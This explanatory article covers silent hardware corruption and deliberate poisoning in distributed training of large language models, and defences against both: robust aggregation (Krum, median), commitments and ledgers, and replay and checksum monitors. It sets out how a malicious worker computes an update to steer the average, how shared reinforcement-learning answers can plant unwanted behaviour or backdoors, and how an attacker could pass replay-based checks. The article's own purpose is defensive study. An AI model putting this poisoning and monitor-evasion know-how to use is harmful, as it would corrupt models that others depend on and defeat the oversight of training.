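# Corruption and poisoning in distributed neural network training, and how it can be monitored

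## How a network is trained on many machines, and where corruption can enter

Distributed training uses many computers to train a single neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training gradually adjusts those numbers until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers spread the work across many chips because a large language model has billions of weights, often too many for one chip to hold, and learns from more text than one chip could process in a reasonable time. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly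 because of faults in GPUs or memory.

An interruption to training is visible, but a fault that damages the model while training continues is harder to detect. The cause can be a chip that computes a wrong number, a participant's mistake, or deliberate sabotage. Because the machines are all training one model, a bad contribution from one machine can affect every copy. How it spreads depends on what the machines send each other.

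### One training step

On a single machine, a step begins with a small random sample of the training data, called a batch. The machine runs the batch through the network (the forward pass) and compares the output with the right answer. The comparison yields one number, the loss, which is higher the worse the output was. The machine then works backwards through the network's layers (the backward pass) to find the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Last, an optimizer moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, the rule is

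*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *γ* · *g*ₜ

where *x*ₜ stands for the weights at step *t*, *g*ₜ for the gradient and *γ* for the step size, or learning rate. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48.

Training repeats this step many times, each time starting from the weights the last step produced. Later steps often correct a single small error, because each update is computed to reduce the loss from the current weights. They do not correct an error that recurs at every step. They also do not correct an error that leaves the loss unchanged, because updates are based only on the loss.

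### Four ways of dividing the work

Here, a worker is a machine or group of machines that does part of the training computation, and a peer is a worker that belongs to an independent party. An update is whatever a worker sends to change the shared model.

The simplest arrangement is data parallelism, in which every worker holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on a different part of the batch. The workers' gradients are then combined into one, a step called aggregation that normally means taking the average, and every copy of the model takes the same step. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of organising the averaging. A parameter server is one machine that collects all the gradients and sends back the result, but it becomes a bottleneck when there are many workers. All-Reduce is a family of methods in which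 the workers do the averaging themselves. In one variant with ten workers, each worker cuts its gradient into ten slices and sends one slice to each worker, which averages the slices it receives and returns the result. Corruption can therefore enter through the data a worker reads, the gradient it sends, or the averaging, whether a server does all of it or each worker averages one slice.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data. Each worker holds only some of the layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the next stage. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, used this method to train a model of 8.6 billion parameters over the internet in 40 days, on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. The model had seven stages, with several workers holding copies of each, and each small portion of a batch passed through one worker per stage. Workers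 send activations (the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next) forward to the next stage, and gradients back to the previous one.

Suppose a worker in the third stage returns wrong activations. The workers in stages four to seven then compute correctly on wrong inputs, so the loss is wrong, and the gradients carry the error back to the earlier stages. One worker can therefore corrupt the updates of all seven stages for every portion of data it processes. No other worker in the third stage has processed the same portion, so there is no second result to compare with the first.

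Both arrangements need a lot of network traffic. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a 671-billion-parameter model with plain data parallelism over a typical home connection would take about 5,000 years. A third approach reduces traffic by exchanging updates rarely. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each worker takes many optimizer steps alone before it sends anything. With eight workers, this method matched ordinary synchronous training while communicating 500 times less.

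What the worker sends in this scheme is a pseudo-gradient: the difference between the shared weights it started from and the weights it has reached. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, writes the pseudo-gradient of worker *m* after *H* local steps, and the average over *M* workers, as

Δₘ = *θ*ₘ(*t* − *H*) − *θ*ₘ(*t*),  Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / *M*

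where *θ*ₘ(*t*) is the worker's weights at step *t*. A second, "outer" optimizer then treats Δ as though it were a gradient. If a weight began at 5.0 and the worker's local training brought it to 4.2, the pseudo-gradient for that weight is 0.8.

The receiver sees only the worker's starting and final weights, not the steps between them. It receives one long list of differences whether a chip made an error at local step 37, the worker used the wrong data, or the worker skipped most of its steps. Checking the list directly requires redoing the local steps, which takes about as much computation as the original work. The outer optimizer can also prolong the harm from a bad update. As *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026) explains, it often applies momentum, which means it keeps a fading running total of past updates and uses that total to change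 the weights. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, about a third of a bad update is still in the total ten rounds later.

The fourth arrangement is used in a later phase, when a language model that has already learned from text improves by reinforcement learning. The model tries out answers and shifts towards those that earn a high score. Workers can exchange plain text in this arrangement. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one question, and an automatic rule scores each, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The score *r* of an answer is converted to an "advantage", (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. For four answers with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Training then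 makes every word of a +1 answer more likely and every word of a −1 answer less likely.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied a version of GRPO in which independent machines write answers, share them, and each train on the whole collection. The scoring rule checks only the format and the final result, so an answer can contain something unwanted and still earn full marks. Because training reinforces every word of that answer, the honest machines learn the unwanted part too. In tests on mathematics and coding tasks with small models, these attacks succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that GRPO with an automatic score is close to immune to another familiar attack, the planting of false human preference ratings, because it uses no such ratings. That does not protect it from unwanted content in answers written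 by strangers.

### Why a plain average is fragile

Suppose ten workers train a model with a single weight. Nine honest workers each send an update of +1, and the tenth sends −19. The average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so the model takes a step of the right size in the wrong direction. Using the median, which is the middle value when the updates are sorted, would have given +1.

Nothing is special about −19. Let *n* be the number of workers, *S* the sum of the honest updates and *U* the result an attacker would like. The attacker, who controls one worker, has to send a value *v* for which (*S* + *v*) / *n* = *U*, and so

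*v* = *nU* − *S*

With *n* = 10, *S* = 9 and *U* = −1, the formula gives −19. It applies separately to each of the billions of weights in a real model. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one corrupt worker can control the result in this way under any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero number and adds the results, so counting some workers' updates more than others' does not prevent the attack.

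The proof assumes the attacker knows everyone else's updates, but an estimate can be enough. If the attacker has to guess *S*, the average misses the target by only the error of the guess divided by *n*. In the example, if the attacker guesses 7 instead of 9, the worker sends −17, the average is −0.8, and the step still goes backwards.

The attack in this example is easier to defend against than one in real training, for two reasons. First, a value of −19 is easy to spot among ones, and with a thousand workers the attacker would need −1,999, so a cap on the size of updates would stop it. Second, in real training, honest workers' updates also differ from each other because each worker has seen different data, and a patient attacker can keep its updates within that normal variation. Even in this example, the median stays at +1 only while fewer than half of the ten workers are bad.

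### Accidents, attacks and bad data

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through a fault or on purpose. This definition is convenient for proofs because a defence that withstands arbitrary behaviour also withstands broken hardware. For monitoring, however, it covers cases that need different treatment, so it helps to distinguish them by whether the error is intentional and where it lies.

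| | The computation is wrong | The computation is right, the data is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | A chip returns a wrong product and raises no error (silent data corruption) | A careless participant trains on mislabelled or damaged files |
| **On purpose** | A participant sends an invented update | A participant plants harmful examples in the training data (data poisoning) |

Recomputation distinguishes errors in the computation from bad data. If a second machine repeats the step from the same weights on the same batch and its result differs by more than small rounding differences, the first computation was wrong. If the batch itself was bad, the second machine reproduces the damage and the check passes. Any system that monitors training by redoing parts of it therefore needs another way to check the data.

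The rows differ in whether the corruption is deliberate. An attacker who knows an alarm threshold will adjust the errors to stay below it, unlike a faulty chip. Accidents happen even where everyone is trustworthy. Gorbunov and colleagues consider both, noting that one peer can ruin a whole run "deliberately or by mistake". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes accidental flaws.

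For deliberate corruption, the NIST classification separates data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters, for example by sending malicious updates. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack makes the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An availability attack tends to show up in the loss, but a backdoor may barely change it, because ordinary training and test data do not contain the trigger.

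Shared answers in reinforcement learning belong in more than one column. A participant who writes an answer by hand instead of letting the model generate it has not done the computation that the others expect. The machines that then train on the answer compute correctly, but on bad data.

### Who may take part

Which of these cases is most worrying depends on who owns the machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that policy discussions often confuse two situations. In what they call distributed training, a central entity coordinates work across data centres that are far apart. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computing power and no central entity coordinates it. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different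 continents. The two use much the same algorithms, and a company with several data centres benefits as much as a group of volunteers when workers communicate less often. Kryś and colleagues calculate that if a batch takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60, workers spend 6.25 percent of their time computing when they communicate after every batch, and over 97 percent when they communicate every 500 batches.

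Networks differ in who may join as well as in who coordinates them. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) calls a network "permissioned" if some authority must approve those who write to the shared record, and "permissionless" if it is open to anyone. People now use the same terms for training, and combining them with the distinction of Kryś and colleagues gives three settings.

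In a cluster owned by one company, the owner controls all the hardware and software. Accidents are the usual problem, and an attacker has to break in or be an employee. Designs for this setting rely heavily on trust. For example, the central synchronizer in Decoupled DiLoCo weights each worker's contribution by the number of words and steps the worker reports having processed. This is sensible when all the machines have the same owner, but if strangers ran them, a participant could gain influence by reporting false numbers.

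In a permissioned collaboration, several organisations train one model together and know each other's identities. They may not trust each other fully, and none of them can inspect the others' machines, but because they know who each participant is, they can revoke a misbehaving participant's access or take it to court.

In a permissionless run, anyone with suitable hardware can join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way over ordinary internet connections by peers who could join and leave freely. Participants can't be counted reliably in such a run because one person can register many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. A person who registered six of the ten workers in the example above would control the median.

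Real projects do not always fit one category. Agora, which Avraham and colleagues call permissionless, is open to outsiders, but a single component called the Authorizer admits each worker, checks its software and assigns it to a stage. Pluralis also hosts the services that monitor the run. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. Open runs are also still small. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models at the time.

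### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

Monitoring across organisations needs records that nobody can later change without being noticed. A few cryptographic tools provide such records, and a small example shows how they fit together. Four workers, A, B, C and D, are at step 7 of a run. A, B and C have each computed an update of +1. D's honest update would also be +1, but its owner wants to push the average to −1, so D sends 4 × (−1) − 3 = −7, using the formula above.

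A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is one digit or a whole model. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a. Yaga and colleagues estimate that finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

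A commitment uses a hash to fix a value before anyone reveals it. At step 7, each worker publishes the hash of its update joined to a random number. The workers reveal their updates and random numbers only after all four hashes are published, and everyone can then check that each update matches its hash. Without the random number, D's owner could hash +1, +2 and so on until one matched A's hash, and learn A's update early. The commitment stops D's owner from waiting for the others' updates and then computing −7 to fit, though a good guess could still work. Gorbunov and colleagues use hashes this way, with every peer broadcasting the hash of its gradient before the averaging starts.

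A digital signature ties a message to its sender. Each worker signs its hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the worker's public key. D's owner cannot later claim that the hash came from somebody else, unless someone stole D's key.

A long run produces millions of hashes, which a Merkle tree condenses into one by hashing them in pairs. With four updates, from A, B, C and D, joining A's and B's hashes and hashing the result gives one value, and doing the same for C and D gives another. Joining and hashing those two values gives the root, 32 bytes that represent all four updates. To prove to an auditor that the root includes A's update, A needs to supply only its update and random number, B's hash, and the joint value for C and D. The auditor recomputes the root and checks that it matches the stored one. For a million records, the same proof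 takes about twenty hashes.

The root for step 7 then goes into a ledger, an append-only record that makes later changes to its entries detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone later replaces D's −7 with +1, this changes D's hash, the root, and the hash of every entry from step 7 onwards. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash will notice the change. However, Yaga and colleagues point out that if one organisation holds the only copy of the ledger, users have to trust it to record everything it receives and not to alter earlier entries. A blockchain is a ledger with copies held by many parties, who follow rules for agreeing on each new entry.

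The record establishes who sent what and when, but not that −7 was the wrong update to send. Anyone who recomputes D's step from the same weights and data and gets +1 can use the record to prove the discrepancy.

Monitoring systems built from these parts fall into two broad families. In the first, a central authority decides who may take part, checks the work as it arrives, or certifies the result. When it uses a digital signature to vouch for a participant, a machine or a whole run, it acts as a certification authority, and others rely on its signature instead of repeating its checks. In the second, workers record commitments to their data, updates and checkpoints (saved states from which training can resume exactly) in a ledger. Other parties, often called validators, then pick some of the recorded steps, recompute them from a checkpoint (called replay), and check the results against the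 record. A system can also combine the two, with a coordinator that admits the workers and a public ledger that holds their records.

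## Faulty chips in large training clusters

Silent data corruption happens even where one company owns every machine and trusts everyone who works on them, because chips wear out. GPU memory stores extra bits that reveal when a bit has flipped, and network links have similar checks. The circuits that multiply and add mostly have no such protection, and *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study from Amazon, points out that the checks do not cover every block of an accelerator. A damaged multiplier returns a wrong number in the usual format, and the program continues to run using that number.

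The size of the error depends on which bits are wrong. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the top scale bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A fault can also change several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors.

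Two papers from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describe faulty GPUs from its own clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a defective GPU. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs. Some failed every time the team replayed the work that had exposed them, others failed about once in 100 million replays, and many failed only for particular operations or ranges of input. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked normal. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy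 computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

### From one chip to every copy of the model

Suppose 1,000 workers each hold a copy of the model, and the gradient for one weight should be 0.01 on all of them, but one faulty chip returns 20. The average is (999 × 0.01 + 20) / 1,000, or about 0.03, and All-Reduce delivers that number to every worker. With plain gradient descent, every copy then takes a step for that weight about three times as long as it should be. The copies still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. At the next step, the 999 healthy machines compute their gradients correctly, but from a wrong weight. If the faulty chip returns infinity instead, the average is infinite and the run breaks down, which is easier to notice.

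According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. The paper adds that the error with the largest initial deviation is not necessarily the most harmful.

In a very large model, each machine holds only part of the weights, so engineers can trace corrupted weights to a particular machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a model with 2 trillion parameters in which the values of 32 neighbouring parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

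### How often it happens

Silent data corruption was known in ordinary processors before it became a problem in training. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, reported tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and warned that a single case could take months to debug. In its first *Gemini* report (2023), Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the Llama 3 run's 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that only six of those interruptions were cases of silent corruption.

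Meta's newer figures come from a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions, 5.5 percent of the total, to silent corruption or numerical failures. This category is broader than the one used for the earlier six, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. All 37 came from seven machines, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

For ByteDance's count, Lei and colleagues checked computations during training instead of counting interruptions. They found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is one incident every eight days, close to Google's estimate for a different kind of chip. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so a count of interruptions, such as Meta's six, probably misses most of the corruption.

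### What fifteen defective machines did to training

Most researchers study the effects of such faults by injecting artificial errors, but Ma and colleagues studied real ones. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption, and they paired each with a healthy machine. The two machines in each pair trained the same model on the same data, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy machines produced bit-identical results under these conditions, so any difference within a pair came from the defective machine.

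They first tested single operations. After each block of the network, they compared the two machines' outputs and overwrote the defective machine's values with the healthy ones, so that no error could reach the next block. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. Node 11 was the worst, with about 2.9 percent of the values its attention blocks produced in the forward pass being wrong. Among the machines that made errors, Node 15 had the lowest rate, below one in 100 trillion. Errors came in bursts, and on several machines the wrong values differed from the correct ones by more than a hundred times the correct value. The true error rates may be higher, because the frequent comparisons reduced the load on the chips. Node 14 rarely failed in this test but produced a wrong gradient at every step in the next one.

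For the gradients, the team let errors run through a whole training step and reset the weights afterwards. They measured

‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

where *g* is the healthy machine's gradient, *g*′ the defective machine's, and ‖ ‖ the length of the gradient taken as one long vector. The worst step on the worst machine, again Node 11, gave 5.1 percent. Twelve of the 15 never went above 2 percent. Here one defective machine computed the entire gradient. In a large run, averaging with healthy workers would dilute an error of this size much further.

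Ma and colleagues then ran 2,500 steps of pre-training without correcting any errors. The loss on every defective machine stayed nearly identical to the loss on its healthy partner, while their weights drifted steadily apart. Node 13's weights matched its partner's exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. Most machines drifted at a similar rate even though their error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues infer that a hardware error only nudges training onto another path, and that the weights then keep diverging because training is itself sensitive to small changes.

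A model can end up with different weights without being worse. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six question-answering tasks. On one of them, CosmosQA, shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7 percent of the answers. When a defective machine changed any answers, it usually changed about 5 percent, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of the healthy result.

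Node 6 was the exception. Its loss spiked near the end of the CosmosQA run, and the finished model got every question wrong. It also scored zero on a reading-comprehension task. Nodes 4 and 7 had spikes on CosmosQA too, but early enough to recover, and on another task no machine had any. Node 6 had not stood out in the gradient test, where its worst error was 0.4 percent, while Node 11 fine-tuned normally. How noisy a chip was did not reliably indicate how much harm it did. NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, calls the effect on large-scale training "poorly understood" in its talk *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*.

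Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in pre-training, and suggest that their runs may have been too short or their model too small. Spikes do occur in production, however. Engineers at ByteDance started ten runs from one checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked in six of them. The spikes did not always come at the same step, as they normally would with a software bug.

### Screening, watching and replaying

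Operators test machines before using them for training. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study runs stress tests and a short training run on each machine, and compares the results with stored correct values. It repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a machine. Meta runs identical training on many servers and looks for any whose checkpoint differs from the others. A vendor's diagnostic suite can take several hours per GPU, and tests can miss rare faults. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run gave a different result. Vendor diagnostics caught two of eight machines that had corrupted training. All eight had passed screening before they entered the cluster, so their faults were the harder ones to detect.

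During training, watching the loss and the gradient norm (the length ‖*g*‖) is the check that needs the least extra computation, because training computes both anyway, but it is a weak check. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10 percent of the values in a training run by up to a tenth, the loss moved by less than 5 percent at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes a method that checks the parameter updates instead and recomputes the latest step when it flags an update as likely to cause a jump in the loss.

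Recomputing is useful only if a healthy machine gives exactly the same answer twice, and by default it may not. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Deterministic training fixes the random numbers, the order of sums and the order of messages between machines. Zheng and colleagues found that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent. The comparison also needs chips of the same type, because healthy chips of different designs can round differently.

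According to the *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report, Google's training system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each device to find the source of any corruption. It replayed about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those replays were due to actual hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 steps overall. On earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours.

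ByteDance's SDCHunter works on a larger scale. When engineers see a loss spike or an unexplained crash, it reloads a recent checkpoint, splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. Each half hashes the numbers that pass between pipeline stages. If the hashes differ, a third replay on spare machines shows which half is wrong. The operator removes the suspect group and resumes training within an hour. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on that group and on a healthy one, comparing the results layer by layer to find the first wrong number and the GPU that produced it.

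Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on GPUs with confirmed defects and on artificial faults:

| Check | Defective GPUs caught | Artificial faults caught | Average delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor hardware tools | 30% | not tested | – | runs offline |
| Loss and gradient norm | 25% | 16–17% | 109–127 steps | none |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Saving and comparing every intermediate value | 100% | 100% | 0 steps | over 1,000% |

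SDCHunter's perfect score is less informative than the 91 percent figure, because the defective GPUs in the test appear to be the 40 that SDCHunter itself had found. The system also starts only after a symptom appears, and 15 of the 18 incidents in Lei and colleagues' count had none.

### Duplicated computation and checksums

Catching corruption that has no symptoms requires constant checking. The most direct method is to run everything twice, which roughly doubles the computation. *Protecting Futures against Silent Data Corruption* (2026) applies this method to general parallel programs. If a task's two results disagree, the task is repeated and the majority result is used. The overhead was somewhat below 100 percent because the duplicated tasks happened to spread more evenly over the processors.

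Ma and colleagues suggest duplicating only a sample of the workers' computations. At each step, an extra "shadow" worker picks another worker, repeats its computation on the same data and compares the gradients. With 100 workers, this adds about 1 percent to the computation, but a given wrong gradient has only a 1 in 100 chance of being checked.

Training often already does some computation twice, because it saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, takes a short fingerprint of each version and compares the two. This found 12 of their 18 incidents. The comparison would miss a chip that made the same mistake both times, though every fault they saw was intermittent.

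AEGIS also puts checksums on matrix products, which make up most of the work in training. If *C* = *AB*, then the row sums of *C* must equal *A* times the row sums of *B*. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with row sums 41 and 93. The row sums of *B* are 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these gives the same values, since 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the chip returns 23 instead of 22, the first row of *C* adds up to 42, and the mismatch with 41 reveals the error. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the product takes *n*³ multiplications and the check takes only *n*², so the check adds little work when the matrices are large.

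Rounding severely limits the method. In bfloat16, the two sums can differ even on a healthy chip because rounding removes most of the digits from each of the thousands of numbers being added. Ma and colleagues got false alarms on healthy machines in this format. When they switched to 32-bit numbers, the check reliably flagged only one of their defective machines. They give several possible reasons, including that many of the errors were too small or arose outside matrix multiplication.

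GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, rounding only at the end. Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, computes its checksum before that rounding, which let it detect artificial errors about 10,000 times smaller than before. When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the multiplication while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the results differ. Checking every matrix product, along with the fingerprints, slowed training by about 2.4 percent on average. In production the team checked only a sample of products, which reduced the overhead to 0.86 percent. Other tests found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed because the error was in a part of the model AEGIS did not cover.

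### The same checks against an attacker

Most of these checks depend on failures not being deliberately timed. An attacker who controls a worker can pass the screening honestly and cheat afterwards. The attacker can also report matching values for checksums and fingerprints that run on that worker. Monitoring the loss and the gradient norm would expose crude sabotage but could miss a backdoor.

Unlike the other checks, a shadow worker that recomputes gradients on another machine can catch a false gradient from an attacker, provided the attacker does not control the shadow worker and cannot predict which worker it will check. If it checks one of 100 workers at random at each step, an attacker who cheats at every step has a 50% chance of being caught within 69 steps, but a single false gradient has a 99% chance of going undetected.

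SDCHunter would be easier to evade because it compares two new replays with each other, not with what the machines originally sent. An attacker who computes honestly during the replays would pass. Zheng and colleagues also assume that at least one replay is healthy and that defects are independent. These assumptions are reasonable for worn-out chips, but an attacker with machines in both halves of the cluster could make them return the same wrong numbers. To close the first gap, each worker would have to commit to a hash of its result during the original run. The operator, or an outside auditor with the checkpoints and data, could then recompute the step on a trusted machine and compare the hashes.

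## Filtering updates by how far they stand from the rest

Honest workers that train the same model on similar data should send similar updates, so a server can compare the updates and ignore or shrink those that are far from the rest. This method, called Byzantine-robust aggregation, replaces the plain average at every step. It needs only the updates and takes less computation than recomputing a worker's step, which takes as much computation as the step itself and requires data that many participants will not share.

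### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed an early and influential rule of this kind, Krum, in 2017. Their proof that no weighted average can withstand even one Byzantine worker extends the earlier formula *v* = *nU* − *S* to unequal weights. Suppose the server computes

*F* = *λ*₁*V*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*V*ₙ

where *V*ᵢ is the update from worker *i* and the *λ*s are fixed non-zero weights. An attacker who controls worker *n* and wants the result *U* sends

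*V*ₙ = (*U* − *λ*₁*V*₁ − … − *λ*ₙ₋₁*V*ₙ₋₁) / *λ*ₙ

When the server multiplies the attacker's update by *λ*ₙ and adds the other terms, everything cancels except *U*. If *λ*ₙ is small, the attacker sends a larger update. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but setting it would require knowing which worker is the attacker.

One alternative is to pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Two cooperating attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose seven workers train a model with one weight. Five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. One attacker sends −35.1 and the other sends −5, which is exactly the average of all seven numbers. The average has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to the seven numbers, so the rule picks −5. Its sum is about 1,087, compared with about 1,315 for 0.7, the honest update with the smallest sum.

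Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates when it scores each one. With *n* workers, of which at most *f* are Byzantine, the score of an update is

*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ‖², summed over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *V*ᵢ

The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example, *n* is 7 and *f* is 2, so each score counts three neighbours:

| Update | Three nearest updates | Score |
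|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 32.5 + 34.8 + 36.0 = 103.3 |
| −35.1 | −5, 0.7, 0.9 | 906 + 1,282 + 1,296 = 3,484 |

Krum picks 0.9. The attackers can't lower each other's scores enough to be chosen, because each Byzantine update has at most one other Byzantine update among its neighbours here, so its score also depends on its distance from at least two honest updates. Krum's guarantee requires *n* to be greater than 2*f* + 2, which ensures that every update has honest neighbours. With too few honest workers, the attackers could all send the same number and each get a score of zero.

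Krum can still select a Byzantine update if it is close enough to the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the selected update points, on average, in roughly the right direction, as long as the random noise in honest updates is small compared with the true gradient. By their formula, the noise in a seven-worker run with two attackers has to stay below about 14 percent of the gradient's length. Making batches four times as large halves the noise. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a good solution, and the noise may not. The proof therefore shows only that training reaches a nearly flat region of the loss, where Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the selection. It also assumes that the server is reliable and that honest workers draw their batches from the same data.

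Krum compares every pair of updates across all the model's weights, which takes 4,950 comparisons per step for 100 workers. It also discards most of the honest updates, because it keeps only one of the *n*. A variant called Multi-Krum averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores. In the example, Multi-Krum with *m* = 5 returns 1.02, exactly the honest average. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slightly adapted Multi-Krum that tolerates any number of Byzantine workers below half.

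### The median and the trimmed mean

Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, which is 0.9 in the example. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If it drops two from each end, it averages 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 and returns 0.87. Both results are a little below the honest average of 1.02 because both attackers sent low values. The server needs an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers to use the trimmed mean, but not the median.

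Yin and colleagues also worked out how accurate the final model can be. Let *α* be the fraction of Byzantine workers, *n* the number of workers and *k* the number of training examples each one holds. For a simple class of bowl-shaped losses, the error of the trimmed mean grows in proportion to

*α*/√*k* + 1/√(*kn*)

if one ignores constants and the size of the model. The median adds a further term, 1/*k*. With 100 workers, 10,000 examples each and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, both terms in the formula equal 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error that chance alone would cause. Adding more workers shrinks only the second term if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. No algorithm can do better than this formula by more than a constant factor.

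Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, two of which used systematically wrong labels. Accuracy was 88.0 percent without the bad machines and 76.8 percent with them under plain averaging. With the bad machines still included, accuracy was 87.2 percent using the median and 86.9 percent using the trimmed mean. The bad machines computed correctly on bad data, so recomputing their updates would not have caught them, but comparing their updates with the others limited the damage.

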